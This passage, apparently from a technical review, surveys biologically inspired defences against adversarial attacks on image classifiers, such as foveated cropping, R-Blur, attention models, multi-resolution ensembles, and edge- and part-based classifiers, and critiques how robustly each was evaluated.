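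### Cropping around the object

Luo and colleagues tried the simplest version in 2015. They cropped attacked ImageNet photographs, enlarged each crop to the network's usual input size and classified the result. One variant used the hand-drawn box around the object as the crop. Another averaged the network's scores for three crops centred on the strongest points of a saliency map.

The perturbations came from oblivious L-BFGS attacks on the whole image. As in Luo and colleagues' masking experiment, a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five.

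| Network | No attack | Attacked, whole image | Attacked, crop from true box | Attacked, saliency crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.41% | 0.48% | 78.04% | 70.76% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.36% | 1.04% | 83.13% | 78.75% |
| VGG | 85.36% | 0.55% | 82.58% | 81.62% |

Cropping undid most of the damage from L-BFGS perturbations, but these, like C&W perturbations, are only just large enough to cause a misclassification and so are easy to undo. Luo and colleagues also tested FGSM with a fixed budget of about 5/255, using as a control three standard crops taken from the corners and centre regardless of where the object was.

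| Network | Whole image | Three standard crops | Three saliency crops | Crop from true box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.55% | 36.19% | 49.86% | 52.25% |
| GoogLeNet | 17.93% | 48.56% | 61.61% | 61.33% |
| VGG | 12.38% | 28.12% | 48.69% | 48.67% |

The saliency crops beat the standard ones by 13 to 21 points, but this gap may not be due entirely to finding the object. Each standard crop kept about 79% of the picture, so it changed the object's size and position less than a tighter crop would.

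Another experiment suggests that the change in size and position mattered most. Luo and colleagues computed a perturbation on the cropped object itself, which cut AlexNet's accuracy from 81.92% to 1.75%. Shifting the crop slightly to include some background raised accuracy to 76.83%. Pasting the attacked crop back into the full photograph raised it to 75.14%, even though this restored all the clutter the crop had removed.

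### Perturbations that survive a move

To explain these results, Luo and colleagues hypothesised that a crop that moves and enlarges the image leaves objects recognisable but weakens perturbations. ImageNet networks train on objects of many sizes in many positions, but they have no such training on perturbations. For example, if a network's weights alternate in sign from one pixel to the next and a perturbation alternates to match, shifting the perturbation by one pixel reverses its effect.

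They concluded that a defender could always escape by using a different crop from the one the attacker had planned for. But an attacker can plan for all of them. If $T_1, \dots, T_K$ are the possible crops, the attack becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(T_k(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The attacker can compute this average exactly for a short list of crops, or use EOT to estimate it from samples if the crops are random. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the 2017 paper that introduced EOT, reports that ordinary perturbations do not reliably survive transformations, which is consistent with half of Luo and colleagues' hypothesis. But its algorithm finds perturbations that work across a chosen range of transformations.

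Averaging over crops can still help the defender a little. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the correct class's score for crop *k*, measured at the original pixels. To first order, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the average score by

$$\varepsilon\,\Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k g_k\Big\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_k \|g_k\|_1$$

The two sides are equal if brightening any given pixel either helps in every crop or hurts in every crop. If one crop gives a pixel a weight of 0.004 and another gives it −0.002, the attacker gains only 0.001 per unit of change, a third of the 0.003 average from attacking each crop separately. The defence is only as strong as this conflict between crops, which may be small. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 0% against random resizing and padding, a defence that also moves and rescales the object.

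Luo and colleagues did not run an attack over all crops or compare their method with adversarial training. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) noted that foveation had not yet been shown to work against more powerful attacks.

### Uneven sampling and several scales

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) built foveation into training and attacked the complete system. Their "retinal fixations" model resamples the image as the retina does, densely near a fixation point and more sparsely further away, so the image looks as if seen through a bulging lens.

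The "cortical fixations" model takes four square crops around the same point. On ImageNet the crops are 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and the model resizes them all to 40 by 40. The smallest crop keeps fine detail, and the largest shows the surroundings coarsely. Each crop goes through its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the four.

Both models were trained with random fixation points. At test time, they averaged the scores from five fixed points, the centre and four near the corners. An attacker therefore could not change the fixation points, and PGD followed the gradient through every step.

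The mechanisms raised accuracy by about 0 to 30 percentage points over the better of two baselines, for perturbation budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255). Most of these tests used ten hand-picked ImageNet classes. Larger perturbations removed the benefit, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy had fallen to near zero by a budget of 0.05. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was more robust than either model.

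On clean ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 62.90% with retinal fixations, 56.32% with cortical fixations and 59.46% for the ordinary network. The gains in robustness did not seem to come from masked gradients. Running PGD for up to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only slightly further, and attacks that used approximate gradients or another network were less effective than direct ones.

One baseline averaged an ordinary network's scores over five plain crops, much as Luo and colleagues had done. Retinal fixations consistently outperformed it, and Vuyyuru and colleagues concluded that applying a network to different regions does not by itself make it robust. Shrinking each crop evenly and enlarging it again reduced robustness. By elimination, they attributed the benefit of retinal fixations to uneven sampling, which may lead a network to learn larger features.

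The cortical model's ablations give more support to the idea that robustness comes from lost resolution. Splitting the network into branches did not improve robustness, and blurring the crops improved it slightly. Using only the largest crop, shrunk to a low resolution, improved it more, but less than combining all four scales.

### Blurring away from the fixation point

R-Blur, from Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the image's geometry but removes detail and colour away from the fixation point. It first adds random noise. For a pixel at (*x*, *y*) and a fixation point at ($x_f$, $y_f$), it then computes a distance *e* and a blur width σ:

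$$e = \frac{\max(|x-x_f|,\,|y-y_f|)}{W} \qquad\qquad \sigma = 0.05\,W\,\big(1-D(e)\big)$$

Here *W* is the width of the visual field and *D* is an estimate of how sharp human vision is at that distance. In a field 224 pixels wide, σ reaches about 11 pixels. R-Blur mixes a colour and a grey version of the blurred image, with more grey further out.

DeepGaze-III, a model of human gaze, picks five fixation points at test time. Shah and Raj attacked the whole classifier with 25 steps of Auto-PGD, at ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.008 (about 2/255) and several ℓ2 budgets. They also re-tested the retinal fixations of Vuyyuru and colleagues with gaze-based fixation points. Ecoset contains about 1.4 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

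| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Ecoset, clean | Ecoset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 0.1% | 71.2% | 0.8% |
| Retinal fixations | 67.7% | 2.2% | 71.1% | 4.5% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 63.3% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.008 | 61.3% | 43.5% | 61.1% | 47.5% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training was better than R-Blur on both clean and attacked images. R-Blur did better on photographs badly corrupted by weather, noise or other non-adversarial causes. The retinal model gained little on ImageNet, which suggests that its earlier improvements on ten classes do not carry over well to a harder task.

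Even these attacks gave R-Blur an advantage, because Shah and Raj computed the fixation points on the unattacked images and kept them fixed, so the attacker could not move them away from the object. In real use, the system would have to choose its fixation points from the attacked image. Otherwise the checks were sound. The test-time noise was the same for every image, averaging gradients with EOT made no difference, and the attacks had nearly all their effect by step 25.

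Another test does not depend on any particular attack. Shah and Raj set the fixation points in advance and classified up to 100,000 noisy copies of each of 200 images. This gives a statistical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size can change the answer. R-Blur's guaranteed accuracy was close to that of a network trained on plain noise, and R-Blur kept more than half of that accuracy when trained without noise. The blurring therefore provides some real robustness of its own.

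On ten Ecoset classes at a budget of 0.008, removing noise from training reduced accuracy more than removing any other part. The blur that grows with distance had the next largest effect, followed by the use of several fixation points, while the loss of colour mattered only slightly. A uniform blur of nearly the maximum strength gave very little robustness and reduced clean accuracy.

Shah and Raj also measured how much choosing better fixation points could help. They tried 49 points on each image and counted the image as correctly classified if the network was right from any of them. This raised clean accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, but accuracy under attack improved less. These gains are a generous upper limit, since a real system would have no way to tell which prediction was right. Choosing the right region thus seems to help ordinary recognition more than robustness, and training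 noise and lost detail explain more of R-Blur's gain.

### Networks that choose where to look

In the systems so far, the fixation points are fixed or come from a separate model. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, let the classifier choose for itself. Their network, S3TA, first runs the whole photograph through a modified ResNet-152, which produces a 28-by-28 grid of features. Each cell (*i*, *j*) has a key $k_{ij}$, used to find it, and a value $v_{ij}$, which holds its content. A second network with a memory then sends out a query *q* and receives an answer *a*:

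$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{u,v}\exp(q\cdot k_{uv})} \qquad\qquad a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, v_{ij}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are large where the keys match the query, so the answer comes mostly from those cells. The memory network sends four queries at each step and uses the answers to form the next four. The first four are the same for every image, because the network has not yet received any information from the image. After 2 to 16 steps, the network outputs a label.

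Zoran and colleagues trained S3TA adversarially on ImageNet, with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. They attacked it with PGD, computing gradients through every look. In each attack, they tried to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. The table gives accuracy by number of attack steps.

| Network | PGD steps in training | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
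|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.66% | 53.48% | 36.91% | 29.50% |
| S3TA, 2 looks | 10 | 72.30% | 55.08% | 40.13% | 33.97% |
| S3TA, 4 looks | 10 | 72.48% | 56.78% | 42.54% | 37.99% |
| S3TA, 8 looks | 10 | 72.14% | 56.02% | 42.63% | 38.48% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 10 | 72.54% | 57.45% | 44.19% | 38.70% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.62% | 53.30% | 39.56% | 36.18% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 30 | 64.55% | 55.08% | 47.18% | 46.11% |

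Adding attention to adversarially trained networks raised accuracy under the longest attacks by about 9 to 10 points, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Most of the gain came with the first four looks. Going from 4 looks to 16 added only 0.7 points against 1,000-step attacks, although Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which more looks offset more attack steps.

Part of the gain may come from the modified ResNet's finer grid rather than from attention. The modified network keeps a 28-by-28 grid where the standard one shrinks to 7 by 7, and the comparison does not include a network with the finer grid but no attention. The comparison between different numbers of looks does not have this problem.

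Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of both networks, but S3TA stayed ahead of the ResNet. When the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step size, replaced PGD's steps, the best S3TA network's accuracy fell from 46.65% to 36.83% after 250 steps, and that of the ResNet trained in the same way fell from 37.56% to 26.38%. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, S3TA's accuracy fell to 9.8% at a budget of 16/255, compared with 6.3% for the ResNet. At 4/255, S3TA scored 46.75% and the ResNet 39.7%. The best ImageNet networks now score about 62% under AutoAttack at that budget. Zoran and colleagues acknowledged that PGD may not be the best attack on a network that works in steps.

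Some of the successful perturbations contained recognisable pictures of the target class, such as a beaver's head in a photograph of a wallet and a camel's head in tree bark. Others drew the network's attention away from the object. When the target was a bloodhound, some of the four queries moved to a clump of branches in the background that now looked faintly like a dog. An attacker can evidently exploit the way a network selects where to look. However, many perturbations had no visible structure, and the pictures were more common halfway through training than at the end.

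A later system, FALcon, starts from many fixation points and expands its view from each. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) shows that several starting points can still lead to the right label when others fail. But the perturbations for its 1,000 test images came from a separate ResNet-34, so they were not designed to mislead FALcon's choice of regions.

### Many resolutions in one input

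The most striking results came from a defence based on the small, constant jitter of the eye. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) give the network several versions of the whole picture at once. They shrink a CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarge each version back to 32, and stack them with the original. Every version gets its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour.

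They also noticed that an attack on a network's final answer often leaves its earlier layers still favouring the correct class. They therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the results with a rule they call CrossMax. If $Z_{nc}$ is the score that classifier *n* gives to class *c*, CrossMax computes

$$Z'_{nc} = Z_{nc} - \max_j Z_{nj} \qquad\qquad Z''_{nc} = Z'_{nc} - \max_m Z'_{mc}$$

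and takes the third-highest value of $Z''_{nc}$ for each class, or the median when the classifiers are equally good. The two subtractions stop any one classifier or class from dominating. They used no adversarial training for the results below, which are for AutoAttack's version for randomised defences at 8/255.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions only | 41.44% | 25.00% |
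| With CrossMax across layers | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Best adversarially trained network at the time | 73.71% | 42.67% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are based on only 128 images. They also appear to have been measured with a fresh random draw, made after the attack had finished. At the end of the attack itself, accuracy was 21.88% for the four resolutions alone and 68.75% for the full combination.

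Attacks on the defence also produced changes that people could interpret, such as a pear that split into two apples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as further evidence of robustness.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues attacked a demonstration version of the defence with full knowledge of how it worked. Its accuracy under standard attacks was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. In their corrected results, accuracy fell to 11% and 14% under the adaptive attack, with the same budget of 8/255. They traced the difference to gradient masking by the randomness and by CrossMax, which takes each class's score from whichever classifier ranks third. That classifier can change with every small step the attacker takes.

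The first version of the re-test reported accuracy near zero because of a programming error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the image by up to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that perturbations could therefore reach 160/255. With a correctly limited attack on a stronger version of the defence, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which is still less than half the figure for adversarial training.

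Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. The audience at a lecture saw two attacked images, a house that the network classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, and mostly agreed with the network's labels. They chose from a short list of classes and saw only two small, blurry images, so their answers are little evidence of how often such cases occur.

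AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate the robustness of other randomised ensembles. One, built on an adversarially trained network, scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack at the same budget. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the lower resolutions alone had seemed to provide 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but in the re-test the resolutions, the noise and CrossMax together provided 11%.

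## Experiments that classify from edges, contours or object parts

Foveation blurs some of an image's detail, whereas an edge map removes nearly all of it, along with colour and shading, and leaves a line drawing. Some defences classify that drawing, while others add it to the image or use contours to guide training. A further group makes the network find an object's parts before classifying the object. Many designers of these defences hoped to increase networks' shape bias.

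### Adding an edge map to the image

Borji (2020) proposed two edge-based defences in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. One of them, edge-guided adversarial training, gives the network an extra input channel that holds an edge map, usually from the Canny detector. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack the network with FGSM or PGD, perturbing both the image and its edge map.
2. Discard the perturbed edge map and compute a new one from the attacked image.
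3. Adjust the weights to lower the average of the losses on the clean and attacked inputs.

The trained system also computes a new edge map for every image it receives. Borji likens this edge map to a checksum. The network has learned to rely on the edges when they conflict with the colours.

The control used the same adversarial training without edges. The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, with a separate network trained for each budget.

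| Dataset | Budget | No edges, clean | No edges, attacked | With edges, clean | With edges, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64/255 | 96.3% | 65.8% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 64/255 | 73.4% | 32.4% | 77.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 80.7% | 45.0% | 83.4% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 31.6% | 5.6% | 77.6% | 39.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 | 39.2% | 15.0% | 42.5% | 20.6% |

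Under FGSM the gain on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was much smaller, from 66.8% to 70.2%.

These attacks did not account for the new edge map, because Borji computed each perturbation for a network that reads the perturbed edge map and replaced that map only afterwards. Without the replacement, the CIFAR-10 network scored 15.5% at 8/255, compared with 45.0% for the network without edges. The network evidently depended on the edge channel, so the attack concentrated much of the perturbation there, and the defence then removed those changes. An attacker who knew about the replacement would alter the image so that Canny detected different edges.

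Other results also suggest that the attacks did not work properly. On MNIST at 64/255, a classifier that used only recomputed edges scored 91.8% under one-step FGSM and 93.4% under 40 steps of PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack. On a set of cat and dog photographs, the full defence's accuracy rose from 81.7% on clean images to 97.2% under PGD at 32/255, which cannot happen if the attack works.

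For some datasets, the defence also received information that a real attacker would not supply. Borji computed the new edge map from all the channels, including the old edge map. A perturbation of 8/255 barely alters a map made of zeros and ones, so the defence had an almost clean copy of the original edges. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, the defence scored 84.4% under FGSM at 8/255 with the old map and 61.0% without it. The network without edges scored 60.7%, so nearly all the gain came from the old map. The table above leaves out the affected datasets, but Borji's averages across ten datasets include them.

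### Borji's adaptive tests

The Canny edge detector has no usable gradient, so Borji attacked through substitutes. For one substitute, Borji trained a classifier on edges from HED, an edge-detecting neural network, and attacked the two together on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Five steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced their combined accuracy from 79.3% to 0.3%. The same attacked images reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used Canny edges from 76.7% to 54.8%. On MNIST, Borji trained a small network to imitate Canny, and perturbations made through this network also transferred poorly.

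Both tests were transfer attacks on edge-only classifiers, and neither attacked the full defence. Borji did not use BPDA, which would have kept the real Canny detector in the attack. Even so, the perturbations made through HED lowered the Canny classifier's accuracy by 22 points.

The gain from edges also nearly disappeared with "free" adversarial training, which saves time by updating the weights and the perturbation in the same pass. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.9% without edges and 45.2% with them. Leaving the perturbed edge map in place gave 45.1%, so this network seems to have made little use of the edges.

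Borji's other defence extracts an edge map from the image and uses a conditional generative adversarial network to redraw a clean-looking picture from it. A classifier trained on such pictures then labels the result. This version needs no adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, it roughly matched an ordinary classifier on clean images and did much better on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the redrawn pictures were poor and accuracy on clean images fell, although the defence still did better than the ordinary classifier under attack.

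Borji tested the redrawing defence on attacked versions of the original test images, but did not attack through the generator. Borji argued that an adaptive attack was perhaps not feasible, because it would have to fool the generator and the bad drawings would reveal it. But the defence has no step that rejects bad drawings, and an attacker only needs the classifier to misclassify the image.

### Attacking through the edge detector

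Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) ran the missing test in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* Their simpler defence, EdgeNetRob, trains a classifier *f* on nothing but the output of an edge detector *e*:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(e(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

They wrote a differentiable approximation of Canny and used BPDA to attack the detector and classifier together. On Fashion MNIST, 40 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 25/255 reduced accuracy with Canny edges from 88.32% to 39.99%. PGD that ignored the edge detector had reduced the accuracy of Borji's edge-only classifier only from 77.5% to 68.3% on the same dataset, despite a larger perturbation limit of 32/255. The classifiers and Canny settings differ, but the difference in attacks probably explains most of the gap.

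Edges from a neural network were even less robust. With RCF, a convolutional edge detector, accuracy fell from 90.15% to 0.18%. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2020) had already introduced attacks on edge-detecting networks.

Sun and colleagues then changed Canny to make it harder to attack. Their version, Robust Canny, sets weak brightness gradients to zero before it thins the edges, and uses stronger smoothing and higher thresholds. These changes stop an attacker from drawing new edges in nearly flat areas, but they also remove faint, useful edges. With Robust Canny, clean accuracy on Fashion MNIST was 87.00%, and accuracy under the adaptive attack rose to 76.75%.

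EdgeGANRob, the edge-to-image version, adds a generator *G* that fills in colour and texture. Sun and colleagues first trained *G* to turn edge maps into realistic images, and then trained it jointly with the classifier:

$$\min_{G,\theta}\Big(\max_D L_{\text{gan}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{classification}}\Big)$$

Here *D* is the discriminator. The generator receives only the edges, so it can't recover the original image's texture. It can only add what usually goes with such edges, which may make the information easier to classify.

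The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. The attacks on the two defences targeted the whole system, including any generator.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary, clean only | Adversarial training | Edges only | Edges to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, 25/255 | 92.88% | 86.99% / 72.62% | 87.00% / 76.75% | 87.14% / 72.69% |
| CelebA (faces), 8/255 | 98.30% | 92.75% / 81.31% | 94.51% / 82.81% | 95.88% / 84.60% |
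| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.89% | 76.50% / 44.15% | 79.21% / 33.08% | 76.25% / 37.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | 58.55% | 48.10% / 22.31% | 48.20% / 19.53% | 44.30% / 13.55% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.40% | 55.45% / 30.20% | 64.13% / 22.73% | not tested |

Classifying from edges matched or beat adversarial training on clothing and faces, where a few strong outlines carry most of the information. It did worse on all three sets of more varied photographs. On ImageNet, the edge-based network was 8.7 points more accurate than adversarial training on clean images but 7.5 points less accurate under attack.

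The attack had probably not converged on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 steps to 40 lowered the edge-only network's accuracy from 45.26% to 33.08%, while accuracy with adversarial training fell from 45.80% to 44.15%. More steps would probably widen the gap. On Fashion MNIST, the edge-only network lost less than two percentage points over the same steps, so that result is more reliable.

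The method also used more than edges on the last three datasets. On CIFAR-10, Robust Canny alone gave 67.85% accuracy on clean images, 24 points below an ordinary network, and 36.31% under attack. Sun and colleagues therefore added features from a small convolutional network trained as an edge extractor. These features raised clean accuracy to 79.21% but lowered accuracy under attack by about three points. On their own, the added features gave 87.11% on clean images and 0.82% under attack. They may well have reintroduced some of the texture.

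Later designs combine edges with other information. *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (2024) adds a branch of learnable edge detectors to standard networks. It reports better accuracy under FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks than the original networks, but those had no defence and so were easy to outperform.

*ShapePuri* (2026) combines random changes of appearance with signed distance functions, which record how far each point lies from a shape's boundary and on which side. It reports 84.06% accuracy on clean images and 81.64% under AutoAttack. The loss is only 2.42 percentage points, but AutoAttack is a weak test of a randomised defence. An attack that uses EOT and also tries to move the boundary would be a stronger test.

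### Strengthening contours

RCA-SOC (2020), a defence from some of the researchers behind FineFool, refocuses on critical areas and strengthens object contours, according to its title. FineFool would be a natural test of any such method, because strengthening a contour could also strengthen a perturbation that lies along it.

Khan, Wong and Tripp, in *Guarding Against Adversarial Attacks using Biologically Inspired Contour Integration*, borrowed a mechanism from the brain's visual cortex. A neuron that detects a short edge responds more strongly when its neighbours detect edges that line up with it. Khan and colleagues placed a layer that imitates this after the first layer of AlexNet:

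$$A' = A + \sigma\big(A\,(W * A) + b\big)$$

Here *A* is a unit's original response and *W* \* *A* is a weighted sum of the responses in an area 35 units wide around it. *W* was trained on artificial images of line fragments until the increases in *A* resembled measurements from monkeys. The layer altered 22 of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters.

They tested the network with a black-box attack that searches for one, three or five pixels to change by any amount. The attack queried the complete network, so it could respond to the new layer. When it changed one pixel, it succeeded on 8.5% of images for the ordinary AlexNet and 8.2% for the version with contour integration. When it changed five, the rates were 10.4% and 9.6%. Each trial used 300 images, so the differences amount to one to three images, well within the variation between trials.

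The attack was also weak. An earlier study had reported that a single-pixel attack succeeded about 41% of the time against AlexNet, and in these tests changing five pixels worked no better than changing three. Khan and colleagues ran no gradient-based attack and did not compare the layer with adversarial training.

### Contours in lung scans

Contour Attention Preserving (CAP) uses contours to guide adversarial training and leaves the input unchanged when the network is in use. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues designed it to help transformers detect COVID-19 in CT scans (*Toward Robust Diagnosis*, 2022). The disease usually appears inside the lungs, so their outline shows roughly where to look.

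CAP makes a smoothed copy of each scan with a filter that preserves strong edges. In each small window, the filter keeps a fraction *a* of every pixel's difference from the local average:

$$a = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the pixel values in the window, and *t* was 0.003. The filter keeps 93% of the contrast across a strong edge with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 12% in faint texture with a standard deviation of 0.02.

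CAP then uses a copy of the network to calculate a small change to the weights of the attention layers. The change makes classification harder while favouring similar predictions for the original and smoothed scans. CAP applies it during a step of adversarial training and removes it afterwards, so the network has to learn weights that still work when disturbed. Xiang and colleagues also replaced part of the usual training loss with squared error.

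CAP is applied entirely during training, so ordinary white-box attacks on the finished network test the complete defence. On a set of 2,481 scans, CAP scored 92.96% on clean scans and 85.92% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best of the other adversarial training methods scored 92.76% and 80.89%. On a second architecture, CAP's lead under AutoAttack was only 1.4 points.

The contours account for only a small part of this robustness. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images, scored 77.67% under PGD. Changing only its loss, without using contours, raised the score to 84.31%. The complete method scored 85.92%. That further gain of 1.6 points is about eight scans in a test set of roughly 500.

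Adding the contour steps to TRADES before changing the loss gave a larger gain, to 83.50%. But another comparison in the same paper reports 58.35% for what appears to be the same combination, so the size of the contour effect is uncertain. On attacked scans from other countries, CAP averaged 49.56%, about the same as guessing between two answers.

### Hand-designed local features

In *SIFT-Graph*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) added SIFT features, which predate deep learning, to an ordinary image network. The SIFT algorithm finds distinctive points such as corners and describes the brightness changes around each one with 128 numbers. SIFT-Graph links each point to its five nearest neighbours, and a second network summarises the resulting graph. The system joins this summary to the image network's output and passes both to a final classifier.

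He and colleagues attacked the system with PGD. On CIFAR-10 at about 1.4/255, SIFT-Graph raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 4.1% to 41.1%, and clean accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.8%. At about 8/255, the combined system's accuracy was 2.8% with the transformer and 0.7% with a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, adding SIFT slightly lowered the transformer's accuracy at the two smallest budgets.

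The attack may not have targeted SIFT, because standard SIFT selects its points in steps that have no usable gradient, and He and colleagues describe no substitute for these steps. If PGD used gradients only from the image network, the attacker broke the system at 8/255 without trying to move the SIFT points. The final classifier still receives the image network's output, so an attacker can mislead it that way whatever the graph contains. The study doesn't compare the system with an adversarially trained network, such as Mądry and colleagues' from 2017, which kept about 46% accuracy at 8/255.

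### Recognising an object by its parts

Part-based classifiers are trained on images in which people have marked the head, torso, legs and other parts. This adds information about what each edge belongs to, which an edge map lacks. The network learns to assign every position in an image to a part or to the background, a task called segmentation, and a second stage identifies the object from the parts.

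Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) built the second stage of their system, ROCK, from hand-written rules. They describe it in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*. For each class, ROCK keeps the largest connected area of each predicted part and checks which parts touch. A bird's head should touch its torso, for example. The score for class *c* is

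$$S_c = \frac{\sum_{r} N_r\, \mathbb{1}[r \text{ holds}]\, P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

where *r* runs over the rules for that class, $N_r$ is how often the rule held in the training images, and $P_r$ adds up the network's confidence over the two parts. The term 𝟙 is 1 if the parts touch and 0 if they do not.

Suppose a bird has two rules, head to torso with $N_r$ = 900 and torso to wing with $N_r$ = 300. If both hold, with confidences of 40 and 20, the score is 35. If an attacker separates the head from the torso, the score drops to 5, although the network still classifies most of the picture as a bird.

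The 𝟙 term has no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues designed five attacks that avoid it. Four attack the segmentation. At each step, the most general form moves the image *x* in the direction

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{t} \nabla_x\big[F_{l'_t}(x,t) - F_{l_t}(x,t)\big]\Big)$$

Here $F_l(x,t)$ is the network's score for part *l* at position *t*, $l_t$ is the correct part and $l'_t$ is the one the attacker wants. The attacker can target random parts, the parts of another image or only background, or can just lower the scores of the correct parts. The fifth attack drops the 𝟙 term and follows the gradient of the rest of the class score.

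The table shows the result of the most damaging of the five attacks for networks without adversarial training. Pascal-Part-C has 8,609 images in ten classes, and PartImageNet-C has 20,509 images in 125 classes. Every version uses essentially the same underlying network.

| Version | Pascal-Part-C, 1/255 | Pascal-Part-C, 2/255 | PartImageNet-C, 0.5/255 | PartImageNet-C, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
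| Ordinary classifier | 5.4% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 5.4% |
| Segments whole objects | 14.4% | 2.8% | 24.9% | 6.0% |
| Segments parts, no rules | 19.4% | 1.7% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Parts and rules (ROCK) | 28.2% | 8.6% | 31.3% | 10.7% |

Recognising object parts does not by itself make a network robust. ROCK's accuracy was below 11% on both datasets under attacks with perturbation budgets of only 1/255 or 2/255, compared with the usual 8/255. On Pascal-Part-C, marking whole objects without their parts gave much of the improvement.

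The rules provided much of the rest, but the attacks had to work around them, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) warns that the rules may make ROCK look more robust than it is. None of the five attacks concentrated on the narrow strip where two parts meet, which may be the easiest place to break a rule. Li and colleagues also reported accuracy under the single most damaging attack instead of counting only the images that withstood all five. AutoAttack, using gradients from the strongest of their attacks, further lowered ROCK's accuracy on Pascal-Part-C at 1/255 to 23.3%.

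Their gradient-free attacks were too weak to be conclusive. ROCK still scored 52.3% on Pascal-Part-C after one of them made 5,120 queries per image at 8/255. The gradient-based attacks reduced its score to 8.6% with a quarter of the budget.

### Parts with adversarial training

Part labels seem more useful when added to adversarial training. Li and colleagues trained ROCK on images attacked with random target parts, then tested it with all five attacks and AutoAttack. The table compares ROCK under AutoAttack at 8/255 with an ordinary classifier built on the same network. AWP also perturbs the weights during training, and EMA averages them over time.

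| Adversarial training method | Pascal-Part-C, ordinary | Pascal-Part-C, ROCK | PartImageNet-C, ordinary | PartImageNet-C, ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.5% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| TRADES | 25.2% | 27.6% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| TRADES with AWP | 25.6% | 31.6% | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| TRADES with AWP and EMA | 25.1% | 31.7% | 9.7% | 17.3% |

ROCK was ahead in every row, by 1.3 to 7.6 points. With the last method, it was also one point more accurate on clean images from each dataset. The gains were similar with a larger network, from 28.8% to 33.1% and from 14.2% to 20.4%. The absolute figures are low partly because Li and colleagues trained from scratch on small datasets.

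In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin et al. (2023) avoided the problem of the rules by using a very small neural network as the second stage, which receives only the predicted part map. Gradients can pass from the label back to the pixels, so the researchers could train both stages together on attacked images, and an ordinary white-box attack can target both stages.

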